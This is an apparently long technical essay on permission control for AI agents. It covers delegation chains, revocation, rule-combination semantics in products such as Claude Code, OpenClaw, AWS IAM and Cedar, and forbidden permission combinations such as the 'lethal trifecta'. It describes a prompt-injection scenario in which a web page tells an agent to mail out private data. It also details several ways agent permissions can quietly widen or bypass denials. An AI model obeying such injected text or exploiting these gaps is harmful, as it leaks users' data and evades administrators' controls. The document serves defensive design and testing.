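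The two figures of 0.22 milliseconds measure different things and match only by coincidence. All the times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. In *AIP*'s test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay.

Tallam's chains had up to six delegations, and the implementation simulated the agents and the systems they act on. The test compares the engine's output with the formal intersection of the permission sets it received, so it can't detect a set that was wrong to begin with or an agent that acts without checking its permissions with the engine.

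### Why freely granted rights are harder to analyse

Attenuation makes it easy to rule out leaks of authority, which is impossible to do reliably for access control in general. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems that keep a table of which users and programs hold which rights over which objects. If the table contains the rights that a command requires, the command can add or delete rights and create new users or objects. The *safety* question is whether any sequence of commands could give a user or program a particular right that it did not have before.

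Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. They use the table to represent the memory of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and commands to represent its steps. They arrange the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided every safety question could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible.

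Under attenuation, no command can give a sub-agent a right that its delegator lacks. Agents may create any number of sub-agents, but each has only rights in the original grant. Checking that this grant lacks S is therefore enough to show that no sub-agent can ever send outside mail. If the grant contains S, the check doesn't predict which sub-agents will receive it, because that depends on what the agents choose to delegate.

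### Agents that use their own credentials

The guarantee assumes that an agent's authority comes only from the chain, but many agents also have a service account. Suppose an intern with {W, D} delegates to an agent whose service account holds {C, D}. The intersection is {D}. If the agent uses its service account when it calls the contract archive, however, its actual authority is

{D} ∪ {C, D} = {C, D},

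and the intern can obtain a summary of contracts that they may not read.

Norman Hardy described the *confused deputy* problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also contained the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

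Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy problem, because the deputy's authority cannot exceed the intersection of the permissions in the chain. This holds if every call uses the intersection. But Hardy's compiler also had a legitimate reason to write to its statistics file, which the user couldn't change, and a strict intersection would have blocked that too. A deputy like this needs two authorities, and each call must specify which one it uses. The compiler should write its statistics with its own rights and the debugging output with the user's.

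The problem appears in the contract archive's logs as a service account's name on a request that a user started. An administrator can easily test for it by giving the agent an empty delegation and seeing what it can still do, since anything that works must rely on the agent's own credentials.

Wei and Xiong point out that an agent is a deputy whose judgement comes from a model, and that the text it reads can influence that judgement. Their design accepts grants only through a signed channel. An email stating that the finance director has approved a payment may influence the model, but the checkpoint rejects it as a grant because it has no valid signature. The design doesn't prevent misuse of permissions that were properly granted. A sub-agent that properly holds L and S can still mail out the ledger, and preventing that requires labels on the data.

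### Permissions that change after delegation

Tallam's capability sets are snapshots taken at each delegation. This prevents a delegation from growing when the user gains rights, but also from shrinking when the user loses them. Suppose the finance user delegates L at 09:00 for eight hours, and an administrator removes the user's access to the ledger at 11:00. The snapshot still contains L, so the sub-agent can keep reading the ledger until 17:00.

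Tallam's architecture limits how long a sub-agent can keep access that its user has lost. It forbids open-ended delegations and requires long jobs to renew their permissions at intervals. If the system renews them every fifteen minutes and checks the user's current rights each time, the sub-agent loses access at most fifteen minutes after the user does.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter check that looks for revoked credentials at every link each time it verifies a chain, without reusing earlier results. But it compares each link's permissions with a snapshot of the parent's constraints, taken when the parent delegated. If an administrator narrowed the parent's permissions without revoking its credential, the check would still use the old constraints. The administrator would have to revoke the credential and issue a narrower one.

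A system could instead intersect every snapshot with the party's current permissions:

Kᵢ(at delegation) ∩ Kᵢ(now).

The result lies below both sets, so permissions gained later add nothing and permissions lost later stop working immediately. However, every check needs up-to-date information from a server, which gives up the offline verification that the IETF draft is meant to provide. A fifteen-minute delay before a removal takes effect is probably acceptable for reading public web pages, but may not be for payments. A tester can measure the delay by removing a permission from the user during a task and recording when the sub-agent's calls start to fail.

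### Restrictions that disappear between protocols

A delegation can also widen when one system translates it for another. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The policy becomes a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each system performs its own check correctly, but none enforces the restriction to Alice.

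Their translation theorem describes this loss. Write ⟦R⟧ for the set of effects that a set of rules R permits. Suppose a call passes one checkpoint that enforces R₁ and another that should enforce R₂ but receives a translation, τ(R₂). The two checkpoints together permit only effects in

⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧.

Wei and Xiong assume that the translation keeps the list of permitted actions, refusing the whole request if the receiving system has no name for one of them. A restriction with no equivalent simply disappears. Since removing a condition can never reduce what the rules permit,

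⟦R₂⟧ ⊆ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧.

The inclusion is strict whenever the translation drops a restriction that ruled out some action. In the example, R₂ permits mail only to Alice, while τ(R₂) permits mail to anyone. If the translation preserves the meaning of the rules, then ⟦τ(R₂)⟧ = ⟦R₂⟧ and the checkpoints enforce ⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦R₂⟧, as intended. The same argument holds for any number of checkpoints.

The final part of the theorem nearly restates its assumption, but it gives engineers a condition to test. They can use the translated credential to send the service a request that the original policy forbids, such as mail to Bob, and see whether the service refuses. The formula also shows that losing the restriction does no harm if the first checkpoint also limits mail to Alice and no call can avoid that checkpoint, because Alice is then the only recipient in the intersection.

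A safer translator would reject any restriction it cannot express, as Wei and Xiong's translator rejects an unknown action. It could also substitute a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside mail. Some legitimate requests would then fail, but the sub-agent could never receive more authority than the policy intended.

A2A currently leaves much of this to developers. *A2ABreak* (2026) found that when a request passes through several agents, the identity of the agent that started it is lost, so the final service cannot intersect the permissions of the whole chain. A compromised agent in the middle can also keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them outside the original task. The paper recommends putting the originator and the chain in a signed token, and tying each credential to one sender and one recipient.

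*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with several layers of checks, which rejected 14 of 15 adversarial scenarios in an experiment with four parties and a fixed number of links. The prototype separates the authority an agent inherits from proof of who is making the current request. The paper concludes that stronger designs need explicit attenuation and delegations whose origin a recipient can verify.

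Wei and Xiong propose sending four fields with every message between systems: a security label for the data, a hash of the rules that apply, the version of the grant and a sequence number. The hash lets the recipient detect a missing restriction, the version lets it refuse a revoked grant, and the sequence number exposes replayed messages. Neither MCP nor A2A defines such fields. A2A allows extensions, but according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), none of its four official examples addresses governance. Wei and Xiong consider cA2A the closest existing approximation to a translation that preserves restrictions, because it seals the contents of messages and links each delegation record to the previous one.

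## Combining allow and deny rules from several sources

A delegation chain can only narrow authority because each party's permission set limits the next. Rules from a user, a project, an administrator and a vendor rarely work this way. Some grant permissions, some take them away, and most don't mention the majority of actions. Suppose four sources supply rules for the finance agent:

| Source | Allows | Denies |
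| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator | L, C, D | S |
| Project | L, W, D | C |
| User | L, C, S, D | nothing |
| Vendor | L, W, D | nothing |

The agent's permissions depend on how the product combines these lists, and products differ.

### Four combination rules

Write Aᵢ for the permissions that source i allows and Dᵢ for those it denies. Assume that the system refuses anything no source allows.

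- *Intersection of allows.* Every source has to allow the action and none may deny it. The four sources agree only on {L, D}. Red Hat uses this rule to combine a user's departments with an agent's.
- *Union of allows, with denials winning.* One source's permission is enough unless another source denies the action. The result is (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ), which here is {L, C, W, S, D} − {C, S} = {L, W, D}.
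- *First match wins.* The system ranks the sources, and the highest-ranked source with a rule for the action decides. In the table's order, the administrator's permission to read contracts beats the project's denial, and the result is {L, C, W, D}. With the ranking reversed, the agent gets all five permissions, because the user's rule on outside mail now comes before the administrator's.
- *Most specific wins.* The rule that covers the narrowest range of actions decides. If the administrator denies all outside mail and the user allows mail to Alice, the agent may write to Alice. All the entries in the table are equally specific, so there the result would depend entirely on how the system breaks ties.

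### Which laws hold

The lattice laws matter for rule files for the same reasons they matter for permission sets. One source is *stricter* than another if it allows only what the other allows and denies everything the other denies. A combination rule is monotone if replacing a source with a stricter one never adds a permission to the result.

| Rule | Idempotent | Commutative | Associative | Monotone | Can a new source widen access? |
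| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection of allows | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Union, denials win | yes | yes | yes, if the system keeps the denials | yes | yes |
| First match wins | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Most specific wins, ties denied | yes | yes | yes, if the system keeps whole rules | no | yes |

*First match* is not commutative, because if one source allows W and another denies it, the result depends on which comes first. It is still monotone, because making a source stricter can only remove its permission for an action or add a denial, and neither change can give the agent a new permission.

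*Union with denials winning* is no longer associative if a service forwards only its final permission set. Suppose one source allows W, a second denies it and a third allows it. Merging all three at once gives ∅. But if a service first combines the allow with the deny and forwards only the result, ∅, the union with the third source is {W}. To prevent this, the service has to forward its deny list as well.

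*Most specific wins* fails monotonicity because a stricter denial can give the agent more access. Suppose the user allows mail to suppliers, and Alice is a supplier. If the administrator denies mail to Alice, that rule is narrower than the user's, so the agent can't write to her. If the administrator instead denies all outside mail, the user's rule is narrower, so the agent can write to every supplier, including Alice.

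This rule must also handle patterns that overlap without either containing the other, such as `git * main` and `git push *`. If the system uses load order to choose between them, commutativity fails too.

All four rules are idempotent, but another common rule, `onlyOneApplicable`, is not. It comes from XACML, a standard language for access policies that lets policy writers choose the combination rule. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* lists nine choices in its product, including `denyOverrides`, `firstApplicable` and `onlyOneApplicable`. Under XACML's definition of `onlyOneApplicable`, two applicable policies produce an error instead of a decision. Two copies of a policy that allows W would therefore produce an error, while a single copy would allow W.

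### How a well-defined merge can widen access

Let A and D be the merged allow and deny lists so far, and let E = A − D be the permissions that result. Both lists are unions, so E is well defined. Adding a source that allows A′ and denies D′ gives

(A ∪ A′) − (D ∪ D′) = (E − D′) ∪ (A′ − (D ∪ D′)).

The left part of the union contains the old permissions that remain. The right part contains the permissions that the new source allows and no source denies. In the example, the administrator and the user together give {L, C, D}. Adding the project gives {L, W, D}, which is neither a subset nor a superset of the old set, because the agent loses the contracts and gains the web.

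Adding a source is guaranteed not to widen access only if everything it allows is already in E or on some source's deny list. A source that contains only denials always meets this condition. It also can't widen access under the other three rules, provided that intersection treats a missing allow list as "no limit" and most-specific matching resolves ties as denials.

Under union, an administrator's allow list doesn't limit what other sources can allow. To impose a ceiling K, the administrator has to deny everything outside K and keep that deny list up to date. If the vendor adds a payment tool, the old deny list won't cover it, so any source can allow it. Under intersection, the new tool stays unavailable until every source allows it.

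### Claude Code

Claude Code reads permission rules from several levels: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, a user's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. For a setting with a single value, such as the choice of model, it uses the value from the highest level that sets one. For permission lists, it combines the entries from every level, according to Anthropic.

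Claude Code checks all the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. Because it sorts the rules by type and not by source, this amounts to taking the union of the rules from every source and letting deny rules override the rest. A rule's specificity has no effect, so a rule that denies `Bash(aws *)` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows exactly that command. The vendor is also a source of permissions, since Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking. Users can't edit this set, but they can add ask or deny rules that override it.

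Adding a source can therefore widen access. To limit this, when a user opens an unfamiliar repository, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in its shared settings immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user has seen them and accepted the folder as trusted. An administrator can go further by setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore the permission rules in user and project files. That apparently includes users' deny rules, so the setting could also permit something a user had blocked.

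Anthropic documents several exceptions to the general rule:

- *Order matters for exceptions within a deny list.* `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. In the opposite order, `sample.env` stays blocked as well. The exception affects only rules from the same source.
- *An add-on can override a denial.* Users can install "mods" that answer permission checks. If the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.
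- *An allow rule can narrow access.* The `/cd` command, which only the user can run, normally moves a session to any directory the user trusts. Adding one `Cd` allow rule restricts it to the directories on the allow list.

Another exception affects administrators who deliver managed settings in more than one way. By default, Claude Code applies only the highest-ranked managed source that sets anything, apart from a few keys that it reads from all of them. Suppose a company installs a settings file on every machine to deny access to exported ledgers, and later uses the claude.ai console to set a default model. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code ignores the file's deny rule, and access widens even though the console sets no permission rules. Claude Code shows no warning, but its `/status` command lists the sources it skipped.

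Administrators can choose to merge these sources instead. Anthropic advises doing so only if an administrator controls every lower-ranked source, because merging also adds those sources' allow rules. A few settings always take the strictest value, which is the meet of the values set. For example, if administrators set different caps on the model's effort, the lowest cap applies.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a gateway that runs agents and connects them to services such as WhatsApp and Discord, starts by intersecting permissions. *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* describes eight filters applied in a fixed order, from a general tool profile, through rules for the model provider and the individual agent, to rules for sandboxes and sub-agents. A later filter can remove tools but can't restore what an earlier one removed. If the allow lists leave an agent with no tools, OpenClaw stops before it contacts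 the model, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

Adding a filter can only narrow access, but some settings replace or extend an existing filter. An agent's own profile overrides the global one, so an agent with the profile `full` is not limited by a global profile of `minimal`. The `alsoAllow` setting adds tools to a profile.

When several rules match a message's sender, the most specific one applies. OpenClaw's *Configuration* gives an example in which a wildcard entry stops senders from running commands or changing files, but one Discord user's entry adds file tools and replaces the wildcard's denials. An agent's own entry for a sender also overrides the global entry, even if the agent's entry is empty, so adding a blank policy can remove a restriction. The other filters still apply.

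The same entry can cover different things in an allow list and a deny list. Allowing `write` also enables `apply_patch` for compatible models, but denying `write` leaves `apply_patch` available. In Claude Code, the difference is on the cautious side, since `src/**` covers only the top-level `src` directory in an allow rule but every `src` directory below the current directory in a deny rule.

An empty allow list may also break monotonicity by giving more access than a longer one. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a non-empty allow list blocks everything it doesn't name, which implies that an empty list blocks nothing. Deleting the last entry would then make every tool available that the other filters permit.

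By contrast, an empty list in the `gatewayPolicy` setting, which limits what a model can do across a whole deployment, permits no tools. This setting is a true upper limit. OpenClaw applies it after all the ordinary grants, rejects wildcards in it, and checks it again after any hooks have run, so a hook can't get a prohibited request through by altering a permitted one.

These filters only restrict tools that pass through them. Rapid7 lists a vulnerability in versions before 2026.4.20 that allowed bundled tools to be added to the agent's set after filtering, so they bypassed the profiles, the allow and deny lists, and the sandbox and sub-agent policies.

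### Products that only let local rules add permissions

In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services, only the global settings can deny a tool. Rules for a custom agent or a single conversation can only allow tools, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Adding these rules can therefore widen access but never narrow it, although a global denial still overrides them.

The same Microsoft product lets an allow rule override an ask rule, so any user can skip an approval that an administrator requires by adding an allow rule to a conversation. In Claude Code, a matching ask rule overrides an allow rule. If approval is an obligation, as in the ordering of grants along a delegation chain, Claude Code takes the meet of the two rules and Microsoft's product takes the join.

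For unattended runs, Docker's agent has a `restricted` mode that refuses any call not known to be safe. A deny rule always blocks a call, but an allow rule can approve a destructive call even in this mode. A configuration file that adds allow rules can therefore undo much of the protection.

### AWS IAM

Agents that use cloud services also depend on the services' own access rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses both union and intersection in its Identity and Access Management system, IAM. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives these combinations:

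| Policies | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A policy on the identity and a policy on the resource, in one account | union |
| A policy on the identity and a *permissions boundary*, which caps that identity | intersection |
| A user's policies and the organisation's control policies | intersection |

An explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow. Adding a permissions boundary or an organisational policy can only narrow access, whereas adding an identity or resource policy can widen it.

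A boundary is weaker than it looks, however. AWS (2025) documents cases in which a resource policy gets past it. Let I be what the identity's policies allow, B the boundary, R what the resource policy allows, O what the organisation allows and X the explicit denials. If the resource policy names an agent's role, the result is

((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O) − X.

If it names one particular session of that role, the result is

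(((I ∩ B) ∪ R) ∩ O) − X.

Suppose the role's policy allows {L, C, D}, the boundary is {L, D}, and a policy on the contract archive allows C. Assume the organisation allows everything and nobody has written a denial. If the archive's policy names the role, the agent gets {L, D}. If it names the session, the agent gets {L, C, D}, although the boundary leaves out C. An explicit denial of C would block it in both cases.

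AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends capping every agent role with a permissions boundary and giving agents short-lived credentials with session policies. However, a resource policy that grants access directly to a session bypasses both caps, so an administrator who relies on either should also check what the resource policies grant.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. AgentCore Gateway, an AWS service, uses it to decide whether agents may call particular tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the decision procedure:

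1. If any *forbid* policy matches the request, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if any *permit* policy matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

Cedar takes the union of its permit policies and lets any applicable forbid policy override them, so a new permit policy can widen access and a new forbid policy can only narrow it. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that Cedar's developers used automated reasoning to prove that the order of the policies makes no difference.

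The exception arises when a policy produces an error, because the engine then ignores that policy, according to Cedar's security guide. AWS gives the example of a policy that permits a user, John, to process refunds below $500. An administrator could instead write one policy that permits John to process refunds and another that forbids refunds of $500 or more. Both versions give John the same permissions as long as every policy runs correctly.

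Suppose a request arrives without an amount, and the comparison with $500 produces an error. Cedar ignores the policy that produced the error, so the single-policy version loses its only permit and refuses the refund, while the two-policy version loses its forbid policy and allows it. Putting a limit inside the permit is therefore safer. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a schema, and policies that pass don't produce such errors if the requests follow the schema too.

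### Separating "no opinion" from "deny"

The exceptions in IAM and Cedar depend on the difference between a rule that denies an action and the absence of any rule. Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic for incomplete and inconsistent information makes this difference explicit. Bruns and Huth apply it in *Access Control via Belnap Logic* to policies that can return grant, deny, conflict or unspecified.

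For each action, a system can record whether any source allows it and whether any source denies it. The two answers give the four values:

| Some source allows it | Some source denies it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no opinion |
| yes | no | allow |
| no | yes | deny |
| yes | yes | conflict |

Belnap's four values form a lattice under each of two orders. The *truth* order has "deny" at the bottom and "allow" at the top, with "no opinion" and "conflict" incomparable between them. The *knowledge* order has "no opinion" at the bottom and "conflict" at the top, with "allow" and "deny" between them. *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems*, a 2010 paper on combining policies, uses ⊗ for the meet and ⊕ for the join in the knowledge order. The meet and join in the truth order are ∧ and ∨.

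| Values to combine | ⊕ | ⊗ | ∧ | ∨ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| allow, deny | conflict | no opinion | deny | allow |
| allow, no opinion | allow | no opinion | no opinion | allow |
| deny, no opinion | deny | no opinion | deny | no opinion |

Taking the union of the allow lists and the union of the deny lists is the operation ⊕, the join in the knowledge order. A result higher in this order contains more information but doesn't necessarily allow less access, so a merge can give an agent a new permission even though ⊕ satisfies all the lattice laws.

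The system has to convert the four values into a decision at the end. Taking the union of the rules and letting denials win turns both "conflict" and "no opinion" into a refusal. A service that converts too early, like the one that forwarded only ∅ in the example, loses the denial. Keeping the values separate also helps an administrator fix a refusal, because one allow rule is enough to resolve "no opinion", while "conflict" remains until somebody withdraws the denial.

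The logic can also express operations that don't satisfy the lattice laws. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) cites a proof that negation, ⊕, a form of implication and the constant "no opinion" are enough to build every function on the four values. One such function is "first match wins", which uses the second source's decision only if the first source returns "no opinion".

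*The Logic of XACML* (2011) points out that Belnap's four-valued logic has a value for conflict but none for "indeterminate", which XACML returns when evaluation fails. XACML distinguishes errors that may have hidden a permission, a denial, or either. Cedar treats any rule that fails to evaluate as if it did not apply. This is safe for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule would have denied.

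Claude Code handles some broken settings similarly. In an unattended run, it skips a user or project file that it can't parse and continues with the rest, so a stray comma could disable every deny rule in the file. It handles unusable path patterns more safely. An allow rule with such a pattern approves nothing, while a deny rule still protects the exact path as written.

### Properties of a policy language

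In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) propose judging a policy language by how easily people can reason about its policies. They test what happens when a request contains more information, when a policy grows, and when someone divides a policy into parts. They apply these tests to XACML and Lithium, among other languages. The same tests are useful for agent products.

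An agent should not gain access by leaving information out of a request. In Claude Code, this can happen when a rule refers to an optional parameter. For example, the deny rule `Agent(model:*)` blocks sub-agent calls that name a model, but it doesn't match calls that leave the model unset.

A growing set of policies is easiest to reason about when administrators can predict a new rule's effect from its type. In Cedar, someone adding a forbid policy knows it can't widen access, even without reading the existing policies. Under most-specific matching, they would have to check that the new denial isn't broader than any denial it replaces.

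A policy can be divided into parts if the parts' separate decisions determine the decision of the whole. This works for intersection, for first match and, with the four values, for union. It fails for most-specific matching because, when one part allows an action and another denies it, the result depends on the patterns that matched. It also fails for Claude Code's `!` exceptions, because `Read(!sample.env)` affects only the rules before it.

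### A checklist for product documentation

A tester can check many of these points by allowing a harmless tool in one source and denying it in another, then swapping the two rules.

1. Does an allow rule grant access, or does it set a limit on other sources? If it grants access, a ceiling requires denials.
2. When no rule matches, does the product refuse the action, ask the user or run it?
3. Does an empty allow list permit nothing or everything? Does a missing list mean the same?
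4. If one rule allows an action and another requires approval, which wins?
5. Does a setting for one agent, user or project add to the general setting, intersect with it or replace it? "Overrides" usually means that it replaces it.
6. Does the order or specificity of rules ever matter, including for exceptions within a deny list?
7. Does a name or pattern cover the same actions in an allow list as in a deny list?
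8. What happens to a denial if its rule contains an error or its file fails to load?
9. Can a hook, add-on or late-loading tool bypass the combined rules?
10. Does the product show which sources it used and which it ignored?

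## Merging permissions: when two safe sets are unsafe together

The combination rules in the previous section decide on each action separately. An administrator can use them to deny the finance agent outside mail, but not to allow it either outside mail or web access while forbidding both together. Some risks require such a rule because they come from a *forbidden combination*, a group of permissions that are acceptable separately but unacceptable when one agent holds them all. Forbidden combinations often arise when a user connects another tool or agent, because the merged agent holds the union of the permissions, and whoever reviewed the parts may never have reviewed that union.

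### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out.

A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a page it reads. An attacker can therefore publish a page with instructions to find private data and mail it to a given address. An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out may follow them. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. According to Willison, vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products, but they can't protect users who mix tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. A single tool can also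 supply all three abilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes.

In the finance example, the ledger and the contracts are private data (L and C), web pages are untrusted content (W), and outside mail is external communication (S). The forbidden combinations are therefore {L, W, S} and {C, W, S}. This classification is simplified. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, since the address can carry data, so W must be a fetcher that opens only fixed, approved addresses. Contracts drafted by suppliers could also contain hostile instructions.

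Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B asks the user before it books anything. A research browser with A and C runs without the user's data. An internal coding agent with B and C reads only material from trusted authors.

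Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes any change of state. A strict reading rules out an agent with {L, W, D}, since writing a draft changes state. But the rule may also be too loose. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data, as when an agent that reads web pages can also delete files. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that satisfying it doesn't by itself make an agent secure.

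### The shape of the safe sets

A *safe set* contains no forbidden combination and cannot produce one. Assume for now that permissions never produce other permissions, so only the first condition matters. An unsafe set in the finance example contains W and S, together with L, C or both, and it may or may not contain D. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 unsafe sets and leaves 26 safe ones. Three of the safe sets are maximal, meaning that any further permission would make them unsafe:

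| Maximal safe set | What it leaves out | Meta's properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {L, C, W, D} | S | A and B |
| {L, C, S, D} | W | B and C |
| {W, S, D} | L and C | A and C |

The number of safe sets depends on how the administrator classifies the permissions. If internal drafts count as a change of state, only 23 sets are safe. If the web fetcher can send data out, {L, W} is already unsafe and 20 safe sets remain.

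Removing a permission can't complete an unsafe combination, so every subset of a safe set is safe, including its intersection with any other set. A delegation chain that starts from a safe set therefore stays safe, and so does a safe set after a new deny rule removes some of its permissions.

Unions have no such guarantee. {L, W} and {S} are both safe, but {L, W, S} is not. Of the 325 pairs of different safe sets in the example, 96 have an unsafe union. (For a given union T, each permission in T belongs to the first set, the second or both, which gives 3 to the power |T| ordered pairs. Adding these up over the 26 safe sets gives 484 of the 676 ordered pairs, so 192 ordered pairs, or 96 unordered ones, have an unsafe union.)

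A request for all five permissions therefore has no single largest safe part. It contains all three maximal safe sets, and none of them contains another. As with grants below a ceiling, this happens because safe sets are not closed under union, so someone has to weigh the harm of losing the web against the harm of losing outside mail or the company's records.

A set is *minimal unsafe* if it is unsafe but removing any one permission makes it safe. The size of these sets determines whether merging safe sets can be dangerous. Here the minimal unsafe sets are {L, W, S} and {C, W, S}.

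**Proposition.** Suppose the empty set is safe. The union of any two safe sets is safe if and only if every minimal unsafe set has only one member.

*Proof.* Suppose every minimal unsafe set has one member. If the union of two sets is unsafe, it contains a permission x that is unsafe by itself. One of the two sets contains x, so that set was already unsafe. Conversely, suppose a minimal unsafe set has two or more members. Split it into two non-empty parts. Each part is safe because it lacks a member of the minimal unsafe set, but their union is unsafe.

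Ordinary deny lists forbid single permissions, so they cause no trouble when agents merge. A true combination always does, for some pair of sets.

A similar argument limits how many agents a system has to check together. If every minimal unsafe set has at most k members, then at most k agents are needed to supply all the members of one, so checking every group of up to k agents is enough. Checking only pairs can miss the trifecta, because it has three members. If one agent holds L, another W and a third S, the three are unsafe together even though every pair is safe.

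### Permissions that jointly produce new ones

An agent can also acquire a forbidden combination by gaining permissions nobody granted it. Suppose the contracts folder contains a password for a supplier's web portal, the portal is on the fetcher's approved list, and logged-in users can send messages through it. An agent with C and W can then do what S allows.

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, describes such effects with rules of the form

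{permissions required together} → {permissions gained}.

Spera calls a collection of these rules a *capability hypergraph*. The *closure* of a permission set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can eventually obtain from A by applying the rules. A program can compute it as follows:

1. Start with the permissions in A, and give each rule a counter equal to the number of permissions it requires.
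2. Take each permission in turn and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
3. When a counter reaches zero, add any new permissions that the rule yields and process them in the same way.
4. Stop when no permissions are left to process.

For n permissions and m rules that each require at most k permissions, the time grows in proportion to n + mk.

A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden element. To express a forbidden combination in this form, add an element X for "disclose company records", forbid X, and write the rules

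{L, W, S} → {X}, {C, W, S} → {X}, {C, W} → {S}.

The last rule describes the portal. The closure of {C, W} is {C, W, S, X}, so {C, W} is unsafe although it contains neither of the two listed combinations. The number of safe sets falls from 26 to 22.

Spera's counterexample to merging needs only three elements. Let u₁ and u₂ be permissions, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not. This is an instance of the proposition above, and it shows that testing each agent separately, however carefully, can't certify a merger. The problem requires a rule with at least two permissions on its left side. If every rule had only one, each new permission could be derived from one agent's permissions alone, so merging two safe agents would be safe.

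Checking whether a set is safe is P-complete, according to Spera. This means a computer can do it in polynomial time, but running the check in parallel probably can't make it dramatically faster.

A program can quickly decide whether a given set is minimal unsafe, although Spera also states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method unlikely to exist. The program computes the closure of the set, then the closure of what remains after removing each member in turn. The set is minimal unsafe if the first closure contains a forbidden element and none of the others does. Removing more members cannot add anything to the closure, so no other subsets need testing, and a set of b permissions takes only b + 1 closure computations.

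There may be too many minimal unsafe sets to list them all. If a forbidden action depends on twenty conditions, each satisfied by either permission in its own pair, there are at least 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal unsafe sets. A system that can't store such a list can still compute the closure whenever agents merge.

### The telephone company and the 900 trajectories

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the framework to customer service at a telephone company. The example has twelve permissions and forbids two of them, changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Three of its six rules matter here:

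- An agent that can classify a customer's request can read billing history.
- An agent that can classify a request and look up the customer can read payment records.
- An agent that can read billing history and payment records can export account data in bulk.

Spera presents a billing agent and a payment agent as safe separately and unsafe together, but by these rules neither is safe on its own. Both can classify requests and look up customers, so each gains billing history from the first rule, payment records from the second and bulk export from the third. In the second step of a worked session in the paper, Spera lists billing history and payment records in the same closure and marks the session safe.

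The error comes from checking an agent's original permissions against an incomplete list of minimal unsafe sets. Spera lists two: billing history with payment records, and the permission to change payment details alone. The rules produce three more: bulk export alone, request classification with customer lookup, and request classification with payment records.

The example works if the billing agent holds only billing history, dispute logging and credit checks, and the payment agent holds only payment records. Each agent is then safe on its own, but together they can export the accounts.

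Spera works for Minerva CQ, which sells AI software for customer service. The paper projects a net benefit of $20.7 million a year for a large telephone company, but it has no measurements from production.

The empirical support comes from 900 *trajectories*, or recorded sequences of tool calls, in two public benchmarks. Spera reports that 42.6% contain at least one joint dependency, a step that requires several capabilities together, with rates of 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. TaskBench supplies its own dependency labels, but an automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and largely agreed. Their agreement shows that they were consistent, but not how accurate the automated rule was. Results for two further datasets were still pending.

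A joint dependency is usually harmless, as when an agent needs both a flight number and a passenger's name to make a booking. The study suggests that a model with only one-to-one dependencies would misdescribe many agent workflows, but it doesn't estimate how many combinations are unsafe. *Capability Safety as Datalog* later mistakenly describes the same trajectories as sessions in the telephone company's system.

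### Errors in the framework's further claims

Spera also uses closures to recommend what an agent should gain next, for instance to find services it could sell to a customer. This relies on the claim that gains in the closure are *submodular*, meaning that adding a permission to a set never gains more than adding it to one of that set's subsets. The three-element counterexample contradicts this claim. Starting from the empty set, u₁ and u₂ each add one element to the closure on their own, but together they add three, because the closure then also includes f. If gains were submodular, they could add at most two together.

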